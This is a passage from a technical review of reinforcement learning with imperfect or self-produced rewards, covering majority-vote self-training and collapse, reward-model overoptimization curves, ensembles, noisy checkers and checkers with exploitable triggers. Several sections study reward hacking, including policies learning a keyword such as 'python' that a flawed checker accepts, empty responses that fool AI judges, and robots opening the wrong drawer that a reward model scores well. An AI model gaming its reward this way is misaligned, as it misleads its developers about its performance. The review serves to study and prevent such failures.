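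The growth from round to round depends on resetting the reference policy. *SIMIT* (2026), a paper on vision-language models that train on their own answers, proves that with a fixed reference policy, repeated exact optimization changes nothing after the first update. In the table, the wrong answer would stay at 64 percent. The first update still lowers the correct answer's share, and a fixed reference policy gives little protection when β is small. At β = 0.1, a single round raises the wrong answer's share from 40 to 99.99 percent.

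These calculations assume that the vote always picks the policy's most probable answer. With eight samples, the correct answer in the table would get more votes than the wrong one about 36 percent of the time, falling to about 3 percent with 1,024 samples. Chance can therefore make a correct answer win the vote when it is less probable, or lose when it is more probable. For problems with two possible answers, *Co-RL* (2026) proves that the average update still favours the more probable answer. An even split is an unstable equilibrium, so any small lead tends to grow.

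### How fast the policy becomes certain

He et al. prove a convergence theorem for this process, assuming that the majority answer never changes and that each update increases its share. Under these assumptions, the share approaches 100 percent geometrically, with the remainder shrinking by a factor of e^(−1/β) per round. In the limit, the policy gives only responses that end in the initial majority answer, though their reasoning can still vary. These responses occur in the same proportions relative to each other as under the reference policy.

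For fully optimized rounds, this follows from the odds formula. Each round multiplies the odds against the majority answer by exactly e^(−1/β), and the share of other answers shrinks by nearly the same factor once it is small. In the table, that share falls from 60 percent to 36, 17 and 7. The successive ratios are 0.59, 0.47 and 0.41, approaching e^(−1), or 0.37.

Real training usually makes partial updates, and an increase at every update is not enough for the theorem. A share that went from 40 percent to 45, 47.5 and 48.75, with each gain half the last, would rise forever without passing 50. The proof in the paper's appendix therefore makes the stronger assumption that each update covers at least a fixed fraction of the distance to the full optimum. The share then converges to 100 percent, but more slowly than with full rounds. If each update covers a tenth of the distance and β = 1, the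 proof shows that late in training, when the gap to 100 percent is small, each update shrinks it by about 6 percent, compared with 63 percent for full rounds. Early updates shrink the gap less, and the first update from a 40 percent share shrinks it by only 4 percent.

Ordinary policy gradient can violate even the stronger assumption. At the start of each round the policy equals its reference policy, where the KL penalty has zero slope, so one small step follows the reward alone. With two possible answers and step size η, this step adds ηp(1 − p) to the log-odds of the majority answer, whose probability is p. Once the other answer's probability r is small, each step reduces it by only about ηr². With η = 1, the majority answer's probability takes about 95 steps to rise from 90 to 99 percent and about 900 more to reach 99.9 percent. It rises at every step and approaches 100 percent, but not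 geometrically. The theorem therefore predicts the endpoint of training more reliably than the speed.

He and colleagues also sketch an extension to other self-produced rewards. The argument applies when a more probable response always earns more reward, because each update then widens the difference in probability that led to it. Self-certainty, a popular reward, lacks this property. It measures how far the policy's next-token probabilities are from uniform, so an improbable response can earn a high reward if it passes through contexts where those probabilities are very uneven. He and colleagues expect self-certainty to sharpen the policy too, but they do not prove it.

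### What sharpening can gain

*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) explains how training a model on its own outputs could help even though it cannot give the model new information. The model may contain knowledge that ordinary sampling rarely brings out, and training can reduce the computation needed to reach that knowledge.

The main example uses the log-probability of a whole response as the reward. A language model can easily compute this for any given response, but finding the most probable response is intractable in the worst case. Suppose a model starts its response with token A 60 percent of the time and with token B 40 percent. After A, it chooses evenly among ten continuations, so each complete response has a probability of 6 percent. After B, it chooses one continuation 90 percent of the time, so that complete response has a probability of 36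 percent. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, starts with A and misses the most probable response.

Training on this reward raises the probability of each response to the power 1 + 1/β, then rescales the results to sum to 1. At β = 1, one round raises the probability of the most probable response from 36 to 78 percent, and greedy decoding now finds it. Huang and colleagues prove that greedy decoding always finds a response that has more than half the probability.

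The example also shows that a policy can have more than one "own preference". If all ten responses that start with A reach the same final answer, that answer wins a majority vote with 60 percent, but the log-probability reward is higher for the answer reached through B. Both rewards sharpen the policy, but towards different answers.

Huang and colleagues call a model sharpened if it gives its original most probable response with high probability on all but a small fraction ε of prompts. The cost of reaching this point depends on C, the coverage coefficient of a policy that always gives the most probable response y*, which equals the average over prompts of 1/π₀(y*|x). If y* has a probability of 1 in 1,000, the learner needs about 4,600 samples for a 99 percent chance of seeing it once. For the hardest class of models of a given size, any method that only samples responses and evaluates their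 probabilities needs at least about

C · log(number of candidate models) / ε²

samples in total, up to a logarithmic factor. A simple method comes close to this bound: sample many responses to each prompt, keep the most probable, and fine-tune the model on the ones kept. Reinforcement learning can do better by exploring deliberately, if the model class has enough structure for the learner to infer the probabilities of responses it has not sampled. In one simplified class, the cost then no longer depends on C at all.

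None of this guarantees correct answers. Huang and colleagues acknowledge a "tacit assumption" that the most probable response is a useful one. Their experiments gave it some support. In every combination of model and task they examined, correct responses tended to have higher log-probabilities than incorrect ones, and choosing the most probable of several samples beat ordinary sampling. But taking more samples sometimes lowered accuracy, either because the model was too weak or because the method favoured short responses that skipped the reasoning. Short responses have an advantage because the probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. A ten-token guess with a probability of 0.8 per token is about six times as probable as a 200-token derivation with 0.98 per token.

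### Repeated rounds and the starting model

A poor starting model makes a single round unreliable, and Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, ask whether repetition can compensate. They measure the starting model by its policy condition number,

κ₀ = average over prompts of 1/π₀(y₀*|x)

where y₀* is the starting model's most probable response. This is the same quantity as the coverage coefficient C. A model that always gives one response to each prompt has a condition number of 1. If the most probable response has 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, the condition number is about 38,000.

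Fu and colleagues count a round as failing on a prompt if the trained model gives its own most probable response at most half the time. For the hardest problems, they prove that with n samples, the failure rate after one round is at least about

√(κ₀ · log(number of candidate models) / n)

If κ₀ is as large as n, a single round therefore fails on a substantial share of prompts, whatever the algorithm.

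Repeated rounds help because each one starts from the last policy. With exact optimization at β = 1, every round squares the ratio between two responses' probabilities. A response that starts only 1.1 times as probable as its closest rival is 21 times as probable after five rounds. Real rounds use finite samples, and for these Fu and colleagues prove that the failure rate after T rounds is at most about

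(1 / (γ√n)) · [1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2)]

Here c is the lowest probability that the model gives its most probable response on any prompt in any round, and γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between that response and the next most probable one. The second term in the brackets contains the starting model's condition number and shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. Fu and colleagues conclude that repeated rounds overcome a poor starting model.

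The bound supports this conclusion less strongly than it appears to. The minimum that defines c includes the starting model, so κ₀ cannot exceed 1/c. The second term is therefore never larger than the first, even after one round, and unlimited repetition can at most halve the bound. Suppose the starting model's most probable response has probability 0.01 on half the prompts and 0.5 on the other half. Then κ₀ is 51 and c is at most 0.01. If c equals 0.01, the bracket falls from 17.1 after one round to 10 after many, and the remaining 10 comes from the prompts on which the starting model is least confident.

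The bound also concerns only the model's confidence. Fu and colleagues link confidence to quality by assuming that the model's log-probability for a response is a good proxy for how good the response is. The term "self-rewarding" originally described language models that judge their own answers, but the theorem replaces that judgement with log-probability. Success means that the final model usually gives its own most probable response, which may be wrong and may differ from the starting model's most probable response. A model that gives the same wrong answer to every question has the best possible condition number and never fails by this definition.

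### Why the number of problems matters

Some self-rewarding policies end up giving the same answer to every problem. Sharpening the policy on each problem separately cannot explain this, because different problems would still have different answers. It also cannot explain why He and colleagues saw stable training with 128 problems or fewer and collapse with 512 or more.

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, proposes that the cause is the parameters that problems share. The single-problem theories leave this coupling out, as *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) acknowledges of its own. Ding's model has N problems, each with two possible answers, + and −. For problem i, the log-odds of + are

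zᵢ = uᵢ + λv

The parameter uᵢ affects only problem i, while v shifts all problems towards the same answer. In a language model, v could be a bias towards a particular number or answer format. The coupling λ is the strength of v's effect.

For each problem, the policy samples three answers and rewards those that match the majority. If p is the probability of +, a sampled + belongs to the majority unless both other samples are −, so it earns 1 − (1 − p)² on average. A sampled − earns 1 − p². The difference is 2p − 1, and the average policy-gradient update to the log-odds z is proportional to

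F(z) = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

The update is positive when + is the more probable answer and negative when − is, so on each problem the policy becomes more confident in the answer that is already more probable. The update is strongest when that answer has a probability of 79 percent (log-odds of about 1.32). At higher probabilities it weakens, because the policy is nearly certain and its confidence has little room to grow.

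Suppose the policy leans towards + on half the problems and towards − on the other half, with equal confidence, so its log-odds are a and −a. The two halves' updates to the shared parameter v cancel. Now suppose sampling noise shifts all the log-odds slightly towards +, by w. The policy becomes more confident on the first half and less confident on the second. Below 79 percent confidence, greater confidence strengthens the update, so the first half's updates to v outweigh the second's and the shift grows. Above 79 percent, greater confidence weakens the update, so the second half's updates outweigh the first's and the shift shrinks.

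Collapse therefore depends on a race. The shift has to become large enough to change answers before the individual problems pass 79 percent. With a step size of η, the two rates are

- confidence on each problem: da/dt = (η/N) · F(a)
- shared shift: dw/dt = ηλ² · F′(a) · w

where F′ is the slope of F. The first rate contains 1/N because each problem receives only its own share of the training updates. The second does not, because every update moves the shared parameter. Adding problems therefore slows the sharpening of each one but leaves the shared shift growing as fast as before. Dividing the second equation by the first removes time:

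d(ln w)/da = λ²N · F′(a)/F(a)

Adding this up from the initial confidence a₀ to the 79 percent point, where F has its highest value F*, gives the total growth of the shift:

growth factor = exp(λ²NG), with G = ln(F*/F(a₀))

If the shift starts at size δ, it becomes large enough to change answers when δ · exp(λ²NG) is about 1. The critical number of problems is therefore

N ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ²G)

An initial confidence of 0.5 gives the preferred answer a probability of 62 percent. F(a₀) is then 0.058 and F* is 0.096, so G is 0.514. With δ = 0.01 and λ = 0.1, the critical number of problems is about 900. The shift would grow only 1.7-fold before decaying with 100 problems, but could grow about 29,000-fold with 2,000, far more than is needed to change the answers.

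Halving the coupling makes the critical number four times as large, while reducing the initial noise changes it only logarithmically. If the policy starts above 79 percent on every problem, the model predicts no collapse, however many problems there are.

### Simulations and a small Transformer

Ding's simulations of this model, with real sampling and voting, support most of these predictions. At λ = 0.1 and an initial confidence of 0.5, half the runs collapsed at about 536 problems. The formula gives a higher figure, 900, partly because it sets the final shift needed to change answers to exactly 1. Solving the equations without that approximation gives about 700 for the same δ, and the actual sampling noise was equivalent to a δ of about 0.02. In collapsed runs, the majority-vote reward rose to 0.999 while accuracy fell from 80 to 50 percent, because every problem ended with the same answer.

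Raising the coupling from 0.035 to 0.28 lowered the critical number from 5,750 to 60, a slightly larger drop than the formula predicts. Increasing the batch size sixteenfold, which reduces noise, only about doubled the critical number. When every problem started above 79 percent, no problem's answer changed in any run, even when training lasted up to ten times longer. Taking the policy's majority vote over 16 samples instead of three raised the critical number to 1,557.

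Shared parameters can also protect against collapse. If training on one problem makes the policy more confident in its existing answers to others, all problems sharpen faster and leave the dangerous range sooner. In the simulations, a strong enough effect prevented collapse at every training-set size, up to 32,768 problems. In real language models, shared parameters may even correct errors. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) reports that, on problems outside the training set, wrong majority answers became correct about three times as often as they would from resampling alone. Ding's model cannot represent this correction because its shared parameters carry no information about which answers are right.

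Ding then tested the theory on a small two-layer Transformer, the type of neural network behind language models. The model had to decide whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three. Ding trained it briefly with correct labels and then by majority vote without labels, in 924 runs across different settings.

The test gives good evidence that a shared bias can cause collapse. One version of the network compared its output on the original digits with its output after swapping the two halves, so any constant bias towards one answer cancelled out. This version did not collapse in any of 168 runs. When Ding added a strong shared bias back, it collapsed in 335 of 336 runs.

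The theory was much less successful at predicting which other networks would collapse. Ding measured each network's couplings and confidence before the unlabelled training and used them in simulations to estimate its risk of collapse. For each combination of settings and training-set size, the estimate counted as right if it fell on the same side of 50 percent as the observed collapse rate. It was right in 71 percent of cases, slightly below the 73 percent that always predicting collapse would have achieved. The average predicted risk was 46 percent, but 71 percent of runs collapsed. One network's initial confidence was so high that the theory predicted almost no growth in the shared shift, yet it collapsed in 17 of 42 runs.

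The risk estimates did rank the runs well and were usually higher for those that collapsed. They could help a developer compare models, but a low estimate would not show that training was safe. Ding attributes part of the error to the couplings, which the theory treats as fixed but which changed during training in some networks. Ding has not tested the predictions on a pretrained language model.

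The theory also suggests preventing collapse with a bonus for keeping the two answers equally common across each batch of problems. In the simulations, a large enough bonus prevented collapse and preserved accuracy. In the Transformer, the bonus kept the answers balanced in all 24 runs at the recommended strength or above, but accuracy still fell to about 50 percent. The network had learned a rule that split the problems evenly between the two answers but was unrelated to the sums.

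## Experiments with a fixed, imperfect reward

The theorems predict that optimizing a flawed reward can help at first and do harm later, but they don't predict when the harm begins in a real language model. To find out, researchers train a policy on a fixed proxy reward and track a gold reward that the policy never receives.

### Overoptimization curves

Collecting human judgements throughout many training runs would be very expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human raters with a "gold" reward model, which had 6 billion parameters and came from OpenAI's earlier work on human feedback. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scored higher. The researchers trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on these labels. They then optimized a policy against each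 proxy, with either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, and recorded its proxy and gold scores.

The gold score rose, peaked and fell while the proxy score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fitted the change in gold score:

- best-of-n: d · (α − β · d)
- reinforcement learning: d · (α − β · log d)

In both formulas, α reflects how much optimization helps at first, and β reflects how quickly the reward model's errors cancel that benefit. The KL divergence of best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, so it grows very slowly with the number of samples. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning cannot hold very close to the starting policy, because its slope there is infinite.

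According to the formulas, best-of-n loses its whole gain at four times the KL divergence of its peak, and reinforcement learning at about 7.4 times. If best-of-n peaks at a divergence of 4, which takes about 150 samples per prompt, it would lose the whole gain at a divergence of 16, which takes about 24 million. The number of samples needed therefore limits the harm from best-of-n, whereas reinforcement learning can reach large divergences by training for longer.

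If the reward models' errors had been independent and normally distributed, the gold score would have kept rising. It fell, so Gao and colleagues conclude that the errors had a different distribution or that another kind of error was involved. Their result fits Kwa and colleagues' suggestion that errors depend on the quality of the response.

### Reward-model size, data and the KL penalty

Larger reward models gave better gold scores, and the coefficients changed smoothly enough with size to predict the height of the peak. More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. With fewer, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons gave a substantial improvement, but training four times on the same comparisons gave none.

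A larger policy did not exploit the reward model more. Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger one started from a higher gold score and gained less, but both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores.

The KL penalty did not help either, apart from limiting how far the policy moved. At the same KL divergence, a penalized policy had a higher proxy score than an unpenalized one but no higher gold score, so the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may be sensitive to the training settings. Their training algorithm, PPO, also limits how far the policy moves in each update, which slows drift from the starting policy even without a KL penalty.

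Reinforcement learning needed a far larger KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same gain, so KL divergence is not a reliable way to compare the amount of optimization between the two methods. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold scores against proxy scores instead of KL divergence, the two methods looked more alike, and reinforcement learning peaked at a higher gold score.

### Overoptimization without a separate reward model

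Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, measured overoptimization in direct preference optimization (DPO) and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, none of which trains a separate reward model. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize online posts, with seven strengths of the KL constraint. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with human-written ones, and the models' win rate served as the gold reward.

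The win rate again rose and then fell as the policy moved further from its starting point. Under weak constraints it peaked a quarter of the way through the first pass over the training data, so repeated training on the same examples cannot explain the fall. The reinforcement-learning formula of Gao and colleagues fitted the win rates well, but so did a quadratic in d. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for the shape of the curve than for that particular formula.

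Model size mattered more than in the earlier experiments. The smallest model overoptimized almost immediately, while the largest overoptimized less, and hardly at all with IPO. This is consistent with the earlier result on policy size, because in these methods the policy also contains the implicit reward model, so enlarging one enlarges both. For a given model size, the implicit reward's accuracy on human comparisons had no clear relation to the win rate. Penalizing long summaries did not prevent overoptimization, although length is one of the features these methods exploit most easily.

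In both sets of experiments, the gold reward came from a learned model with errors of its own, so a response that fools both the proxy and the gold model counts as an improvement. In a study described by Gupta and Joshi, policies trained with reasoning models as judges produced responses that also fooled the gold judge. The synthetic labels in Gao and colleagues' experiments also agreed perfectly with the gold reward, whereas human raters are inconsistent and share biases. Their curves therefore measure only how far the proxy departs from the gold model, and not how well the gold model reflects what people want.

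### Ensembles of reward models

One way to find unreliable scores is to train several reward models and see where they disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, using a setting similar to that of Gao and colleagues. Two of their methods are forms of pessimism. One optimizes the lowest score from any of the models, and the other lowers the average score when the models disagree.

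With best-of-n, the ensembles practically eliminated overoptimization and improved performance by up to 70 percent, including when the researchers added 25 percent label noise. With reinforcement learning, the ensembles reduced overoptimization in every case and did better than a single reward model. Combining an ensemble with a small KL penalty prevented overoptimization without lowering performance, even though the penalty had given no benefit beyond early stopping when used with a single reward model.

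Both methods rely on disagreement among the reward models. Suppose five reward models in the three-answer example score the worthless answer C at 3, 1, 0, −1 and −2. The lowest score is −2, so training on it does not push the policy toward C. If all five score C at 3, the lowest score is also 3 and the models agree, so neither method changes the result. More generally, if each model's error is the sum of a shared part and an independent part, averaging over more models shrinks only the independent part, and disagreement between models measures only that part.

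Reward models can share errors because they start from the same language model, train on the same comparisons or learn from raters with the same bias. In Coste and colleagues' experiments, the gold model supplied the labels, so a bias shared by raters could not appear. Gupta and Joshi cite a 2026 study in which nine leading AI judges made such similar mistakes that they were worth about two independent votes. For an average of nine scores, this corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44 between any two judges' errors.

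### Robots that learn to open the wrong drawer

A rising gold reward can also hide a growing failure. In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The proxy reward came from Robometer, a model that uses frames of the robot's attempt to estimate the probability that it completed the instruction. The simulator recorded which drawer the robot opened, so the gold measurement did not depend on a learned model.

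The table shows the percentage of attempts in which the robot succeeded and the percentage in which it failed by opening the wrong drawer. The last two columns come from physical robot trials of policies trained in simulation.

| Reward used in training | Success, simulated | Wrong drawer, simulated | Success, physical | Wrong drawer, physical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17.2 | 14.1 | 10.8 | 8.3 |
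| Robometer | 27.4 | 25.0 | 17.5 | 24.2 |
| RoboReward-8B, another reward model | 23.1 | 25.7 | – | – |
| Task completion, from the simulator | 31.1 | 15.7 | 20.0 | 10.0 |
| Robometer on corrected images | 31.3 | 16.0 | 18.3 | 10.8 |

If opening the wrong drawer does as much harm as opening the right one does good, the gains in simulation from training on Robometer cancel out. A developer who tracked only the success rate would still conclude that the training had worked.

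Robometer also looked accurate before training. It scored a random success higher than a random failure 85 percent of the time. In most failures, however, the robot achieved little, which made them easy to recognize. Robometer scored a success higher than a wrong-drawer failure only 54 percent of the time. The average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 for all attempts.

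The closed-form solution for KL-penalized training explains why both outcomes increased. Let P(c) be the probability of outcome c. When optimization is weak (that is, when β is large),

rate of change of log P(c) with respect to 1/β = average score of c − average score of all attempts

An outcome therefore becomes more common if its average score is above the policy's overall average, even if successes score higher. If every attempt received exactly the average score for its outcome, training at β = 0.5 would raise successes to about 30 percent and wrong-drawer failures to about 23 percent. The measured figures were 27 and 25 percent.

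Luo and colleagues used this rule to make predictions before training on another task, in which a robot had to stack a red cube and ignore a similar one. The starting policy chose a cube by its position, so wrong stacks competed mainly with correct ones. Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made from one of the two positions, whichever cube was there. Training raised the share of wrong stacks from 20 to 69 percent when the wrong cube was in that position, and eliminated wrong stacks when the researchers swapped the cubes.

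The rule held in all nine of their main studies, and they made seven of the predictions in advance. Applying it takes 120 to 512 labelled attempts by the starting policy, compared with 5,040 attempts in each training run. But someone must have anticipated the failure, because a person or a simulator has to label it.

Luo and colleagues also found a way to prevent the failure without labels. After each attempt, they copied the simulator's state, returned the objects not named in the instruction to their original positions, and had Robometer score new images. Attempts that opened the wrong drawer then averaged 0.19, below the 0.27 average for all attempts, so the rule no longer predicted that they would become more common. Changing the reward worked better here than optimizing more gently, which only slowed the growth in wrong-drawer failures.

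### The factor J for random errors

Where correct answers are known, researchers can plant errors of a chosen kind in an otherwise reliable checker. Suppose a checker accepts wrong answers at random with probability a (false positives) and rejects correct answers at random with probability b (false negatives). A correct answer then earns 1 − b on average and a wrong one earns a. The difference is

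J = 1 − a − b

If the policy gives a wrong answer with probability p, its average reward is 1 − b − Jp. A correct answer earns Jp more than this average, and a wrong answer earns J(1 − p) less. With a perfect checker these differences would be p and 1 − p, so random errors multiply the average training signal by J. For the checker described earlier, which misjudges 20 percent of correct answers and 20 percent of wrong ones, J is 0.6.

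Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, apply this to GRPO, a common algorithm that samples several answers to each question and measures their rewards relative to the group, in standard deviations. With a learning rate of η, the probability of a wrong answer changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η · J · p²(1 − p)² / √(q(1 − q)), where q = 1 − b − Jp

Everything on the right-hand side except J is positive, so the share of wrong answers falls toward zero if J is positive, rises toward one if J is negative, and shows no trend if J is zero. Rad and colleagues trained a small model to write Python code with different amounts of added noise, and its accuracy rose during training when J was positive and fell when J was negative.

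They conclude that noise with a positive J changes the speed of learning but not the outcome, and that a J of 0.5 requires about twice as much training. Their equation implies a much greater slowdown near perfect accuracy. With 20 percent errors in each direction, reducing wrong answers from 50 to 10 percent takes about 1.9 times as long as with a perfect checker. Reaching 1 percent takes 3.8 times as long, and reaching 0.1 percent about 11 times. With a perfect checker, the rewards in a group become nearly identical as accuracy rises, and dividing by their small standard deviation keeps the updates large. False negatives keep that standard deviation from shrinking, so the updates become smaller.

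With a KL penalty, noise also lowers the final accuracy. Training multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(J/β), compared with exp(1/β) for a perfect checker. A policy that starts at 20 percent accuracy and trains with β = 0.5 would reach 65 percent with a perfect checker but only 45 percent with a J of 0.6, no matter how long it trained.

Limited training can have the same effect. Gupta and Joshi report that in the Python experiments at J = 0.3, accuracy reached 16.0 percent when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 percent when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 percent without noise. The type of error therefore matters even when J is the same.

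### Flipped rewards and wrong labels

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2025), the source of the earlier example, a model learned mathematics with the rewards reversed on 40 percent of the questions. Its best score on the MATH-500 test, 72.02 percent, was less than 4 points below the best score with correct rewards. Training collapsed when the rewards were reversed on 50 percent of the questions.

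Each flip applied to all sampled answers to a question. On a flipped question, every wrong answer earned 1 and every correct one earned 0, so J was −1 on that question, although it averaged 0.2 over all questions. If the model had learned each question separately, it would have become worse on 40 percent of them. The overall improvement shows that the model learned something general from the other 60 percent.

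Lv and colleagues suggest that the model learned to use reasoning methods it already had. To test this, they rewarded 40 phrases that accompany careful reasoning, such as "first I need to", without checking any answers. This was enough to bring out existing abilities, and accuracy on MATH-500 reached 70.21 percent. With continued training, accuracy declined because the model kept re-examining its work until it ran out of space to answer.

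The sign of J predicts some noisy runs correctly and fails on others.

| Run | J | Prediction from J | Result on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B, 40 percent of questions flipped | 0.2 | Slower learning | Best score 3.8 points lower than without flips |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, 50 percent flipped | 0 | No learning | Training collapsed |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 30 percent flipped | 0.4 | Slower learning | Accuracy fell to 0 |
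| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, random rewards | 0 | No learning | Accuracy rose by 21.4 points |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, only wrong labels | Below 0 | Collapse | 9 points lower than with correct labels, but above the starting model |

Researchers disagree about why random rewards helped. Gupta and Joshi, who report that run, list several explanations, including bias in the training algorithm and prior exposure to the test. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest of more than half of the MATH-500 problems when given the first 60 percent of each. The gains from random rewards largely disappeared on a newer test and did not carry over to other model families.

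The run with only wrong labels comes from *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026). Earlier researchers had reported that training on entirely wrong labels lowered scores by less than 5 points. Zhu and Kang found that at least 16 percent of those "wrong" labels were correct. After removing the correct ones, they measured a loss of 9 points on MATH-500 and 8.5 to 10 points on other tests. The loss was 1.5 points when 10 percent of labels were wrong, and it grew steadily with that share. The model trained only on wrong labels did no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in a box, which suggests that its gains came mostly from learning the answer format.

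The wrong labels were answers that Qwen2.5-Math-7B itself had produced, so the policy was likely to repeat them and earn a reward. Its average reward was more than twice as high as with correct labels. Given several attempts at each problem, the trained model solved fewer than the starting model. Zhu and Kang also tried five improved training algorithms with half the labels wrong, and none clearly outperformed the standard method. One of the five corrects for known error rates but assumes that errors are independent of the question.

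Flips and wrong labels therefore measure different things. Zhu and Kang argue that random flips are unrealistic because checkers usually apply fixed rules and make the same mistake every time. Lv and colleagues expected flips of individual answers to have little effect, but Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which flipping 10 percent of individual rewards lowered performance by 3.0 to 4.7 points, more than flipping the rewards of whole groups did.

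### Errors that the policy can trigger

In their arithmetic experiments, Egashira and colleagues trained each model once with a perfect checker and once with each of several deliberately flawed checkers, some with random errors and some with systematic ones. The table gives the percentage of correct answers after training.

| Planted error in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
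| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10 percent of the correct one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

The factor J cannot explain the collapse in the last row. This checker accepts every correct answer, so J is 1 minus the share of wrong answers that contain "python" and cannot be negative. But the derivation of J assumes that all wrong answers are equally likely to be accepted, whereas here wrong answers earned 1 if they contained the keyword and 0 otherwise. Early in training, when about 20 percent of answers were correct, using the keyword earned the reward much more reliably than attempting the arithmetic.

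To find out which triggers are dangerous, Egashira and colleagues trained 51 models, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. The most important factors were how often the starting model used the phrase and whether responses containing it had a higher or lower true reward than average. Common phrases from worse responses led to collapse, while common ones from better responses made accuracy level off early.

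Rewarding rare phrases from worse responses usually did no harm, because training on correct answers made them rarer still. "Reason step by" and "let me verify" both appeared in responses that were somewhat worse than average. "Reason step by" was in 12.8 percent of the starting model's responses, and rewarding it reduced accuracy to 2 percent, with the model repeating its instructions endlessly. "Let me verify" was in 5.9 percent, and accuracy reached 89 percent when it was rewarded. A developer could measure how often a phrase occurs without knowing any true rewards, but would still need to know which phrases the checker wrongly accepts.

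A checker's overall error rate did not reliably predict how much it harmed training. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of wrong answers that a checker accepted by allowing errors in only one direction, such as answers that were too high. This checker made fewer mistakes at the start than one that allowed errors in both directions, but training on it gave worse results. Yet when another checker rejected every correct answer written in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and improved at arithmetic.

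The outcome also depended on how often the checker accepted "python" responses. At 80 percent, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. At 50 percent, the policy did not exploit the error. An instruction-tuned model that never wrote "python" during training was also unaffected. OLMo3-32B showed the same pattern of delays, plateaus and collapse as the smaller models, so larger models were not generally safer.

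### How often a trusted checker must step in

Egashira and colleagues then replaced the faulty checker with a perfect one at regular intervals. For errors that had made accuracy level off, using the perfect checker on one training step in ten was mostly enough to restore learning, though progress was slower. For the "python" error, occasional use only slightly delayed the collapse, and preventing it required the perfect checker on every other step.

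In most cases the policy kept using the trigger but learned to give the correct answer along with it. The faulty checker then accepted every response. GRPO learns from differences in reward between responses to the same question, so it could learn nothing from these identical rewards. Nearly all further learning came from the steps with the perfect checker. The policy still depended on those steps, because the faulty checker alone would not have penalized wrong arithmetic.

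The experiment shows how much outside checking one severe error required, but not how much is needed in general. How often checks are needed will depend on how quickly the policy learns the trigger. On tasks that nobody can check reliably, even occasional perfect checks are unavailable.

### Errors that arise naturally

Unlike planted errors, which are simple and apply to every question, natural errors are often specific to a single problem. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines training on programming problems whose tests sometimes accept incorrect code. The share of wrongly accepted programs did not grow during training in any of the three model families tested, and it shrank in one. According to Gupta and Joshi, the weak tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on other problems by only 0.20. One likely reason is that a gap in one problem's tests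 offers no trick that works on other problems. Still, almost half of the undeserved reward in one run went to programs with real bugs, mostly on a predictable set of tasks.

Mistakes by human annotators did more damage. Zhu and Kang reviewed 600 examples from a dataset for turning questions into database queries and corrected the 62 percent that had errors. Models trained on the original set were 5 to 12 percent less accurate than models trained on the corrected set.

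When the checker is a language model, the policy may learn a trick that works on every question. Gupta and Joshi describe several experiments in which policies learned nearly empty or meaningless responses that an AI judge approved, and then produced little else. These errors were natural, but the policy could trigger them on any question, as it could with the planted keywords.

Most of these studies use questions with known answers, because researchers need those answers to measure the harm. For open-ended requests, Lv and colleagues compared reward models that predicted 85, 75 and 65 percent of human preferences correctly. Policies trained on the first two performed almost equally well, with the more accurate model's policy ahead by a net 4 percentage points. The policy trained on the 65 percent model trailed the best by 25 points. GPT-4o and human raters judged the results after 200 training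 steps, so the comparison does not show whether the two better reward models would still have produced good policies after longer training.

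## Experiments with a reward model updated during training

Updating a reward model on the policy's latest behaviour can remove an error that the policy exploits, but only if the updates use information that distinguishes good behaviour from bad. In the experiments so far, this information has come from human raters, simulated raters with access to the true reward, an answer key, Wikipedia, or only other learned models.

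### Early and late comparisons

In experiments by Christiano and colleagues, agents that learned from 700 human comparisons did nearly as well on eight simulated robot tasks as agents trained on the true reward. Atari games were harder, but 5,500 human comparisons produced clear progress on most of the seven games. In the driving game Enduro, the agent learned more from human raters than from the game's score, because the raters rewarded any progress towards overtaking, and an untrained agent rarely overtakes by chance. In Qbert, the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because clips of one or two seconds confused the raters.

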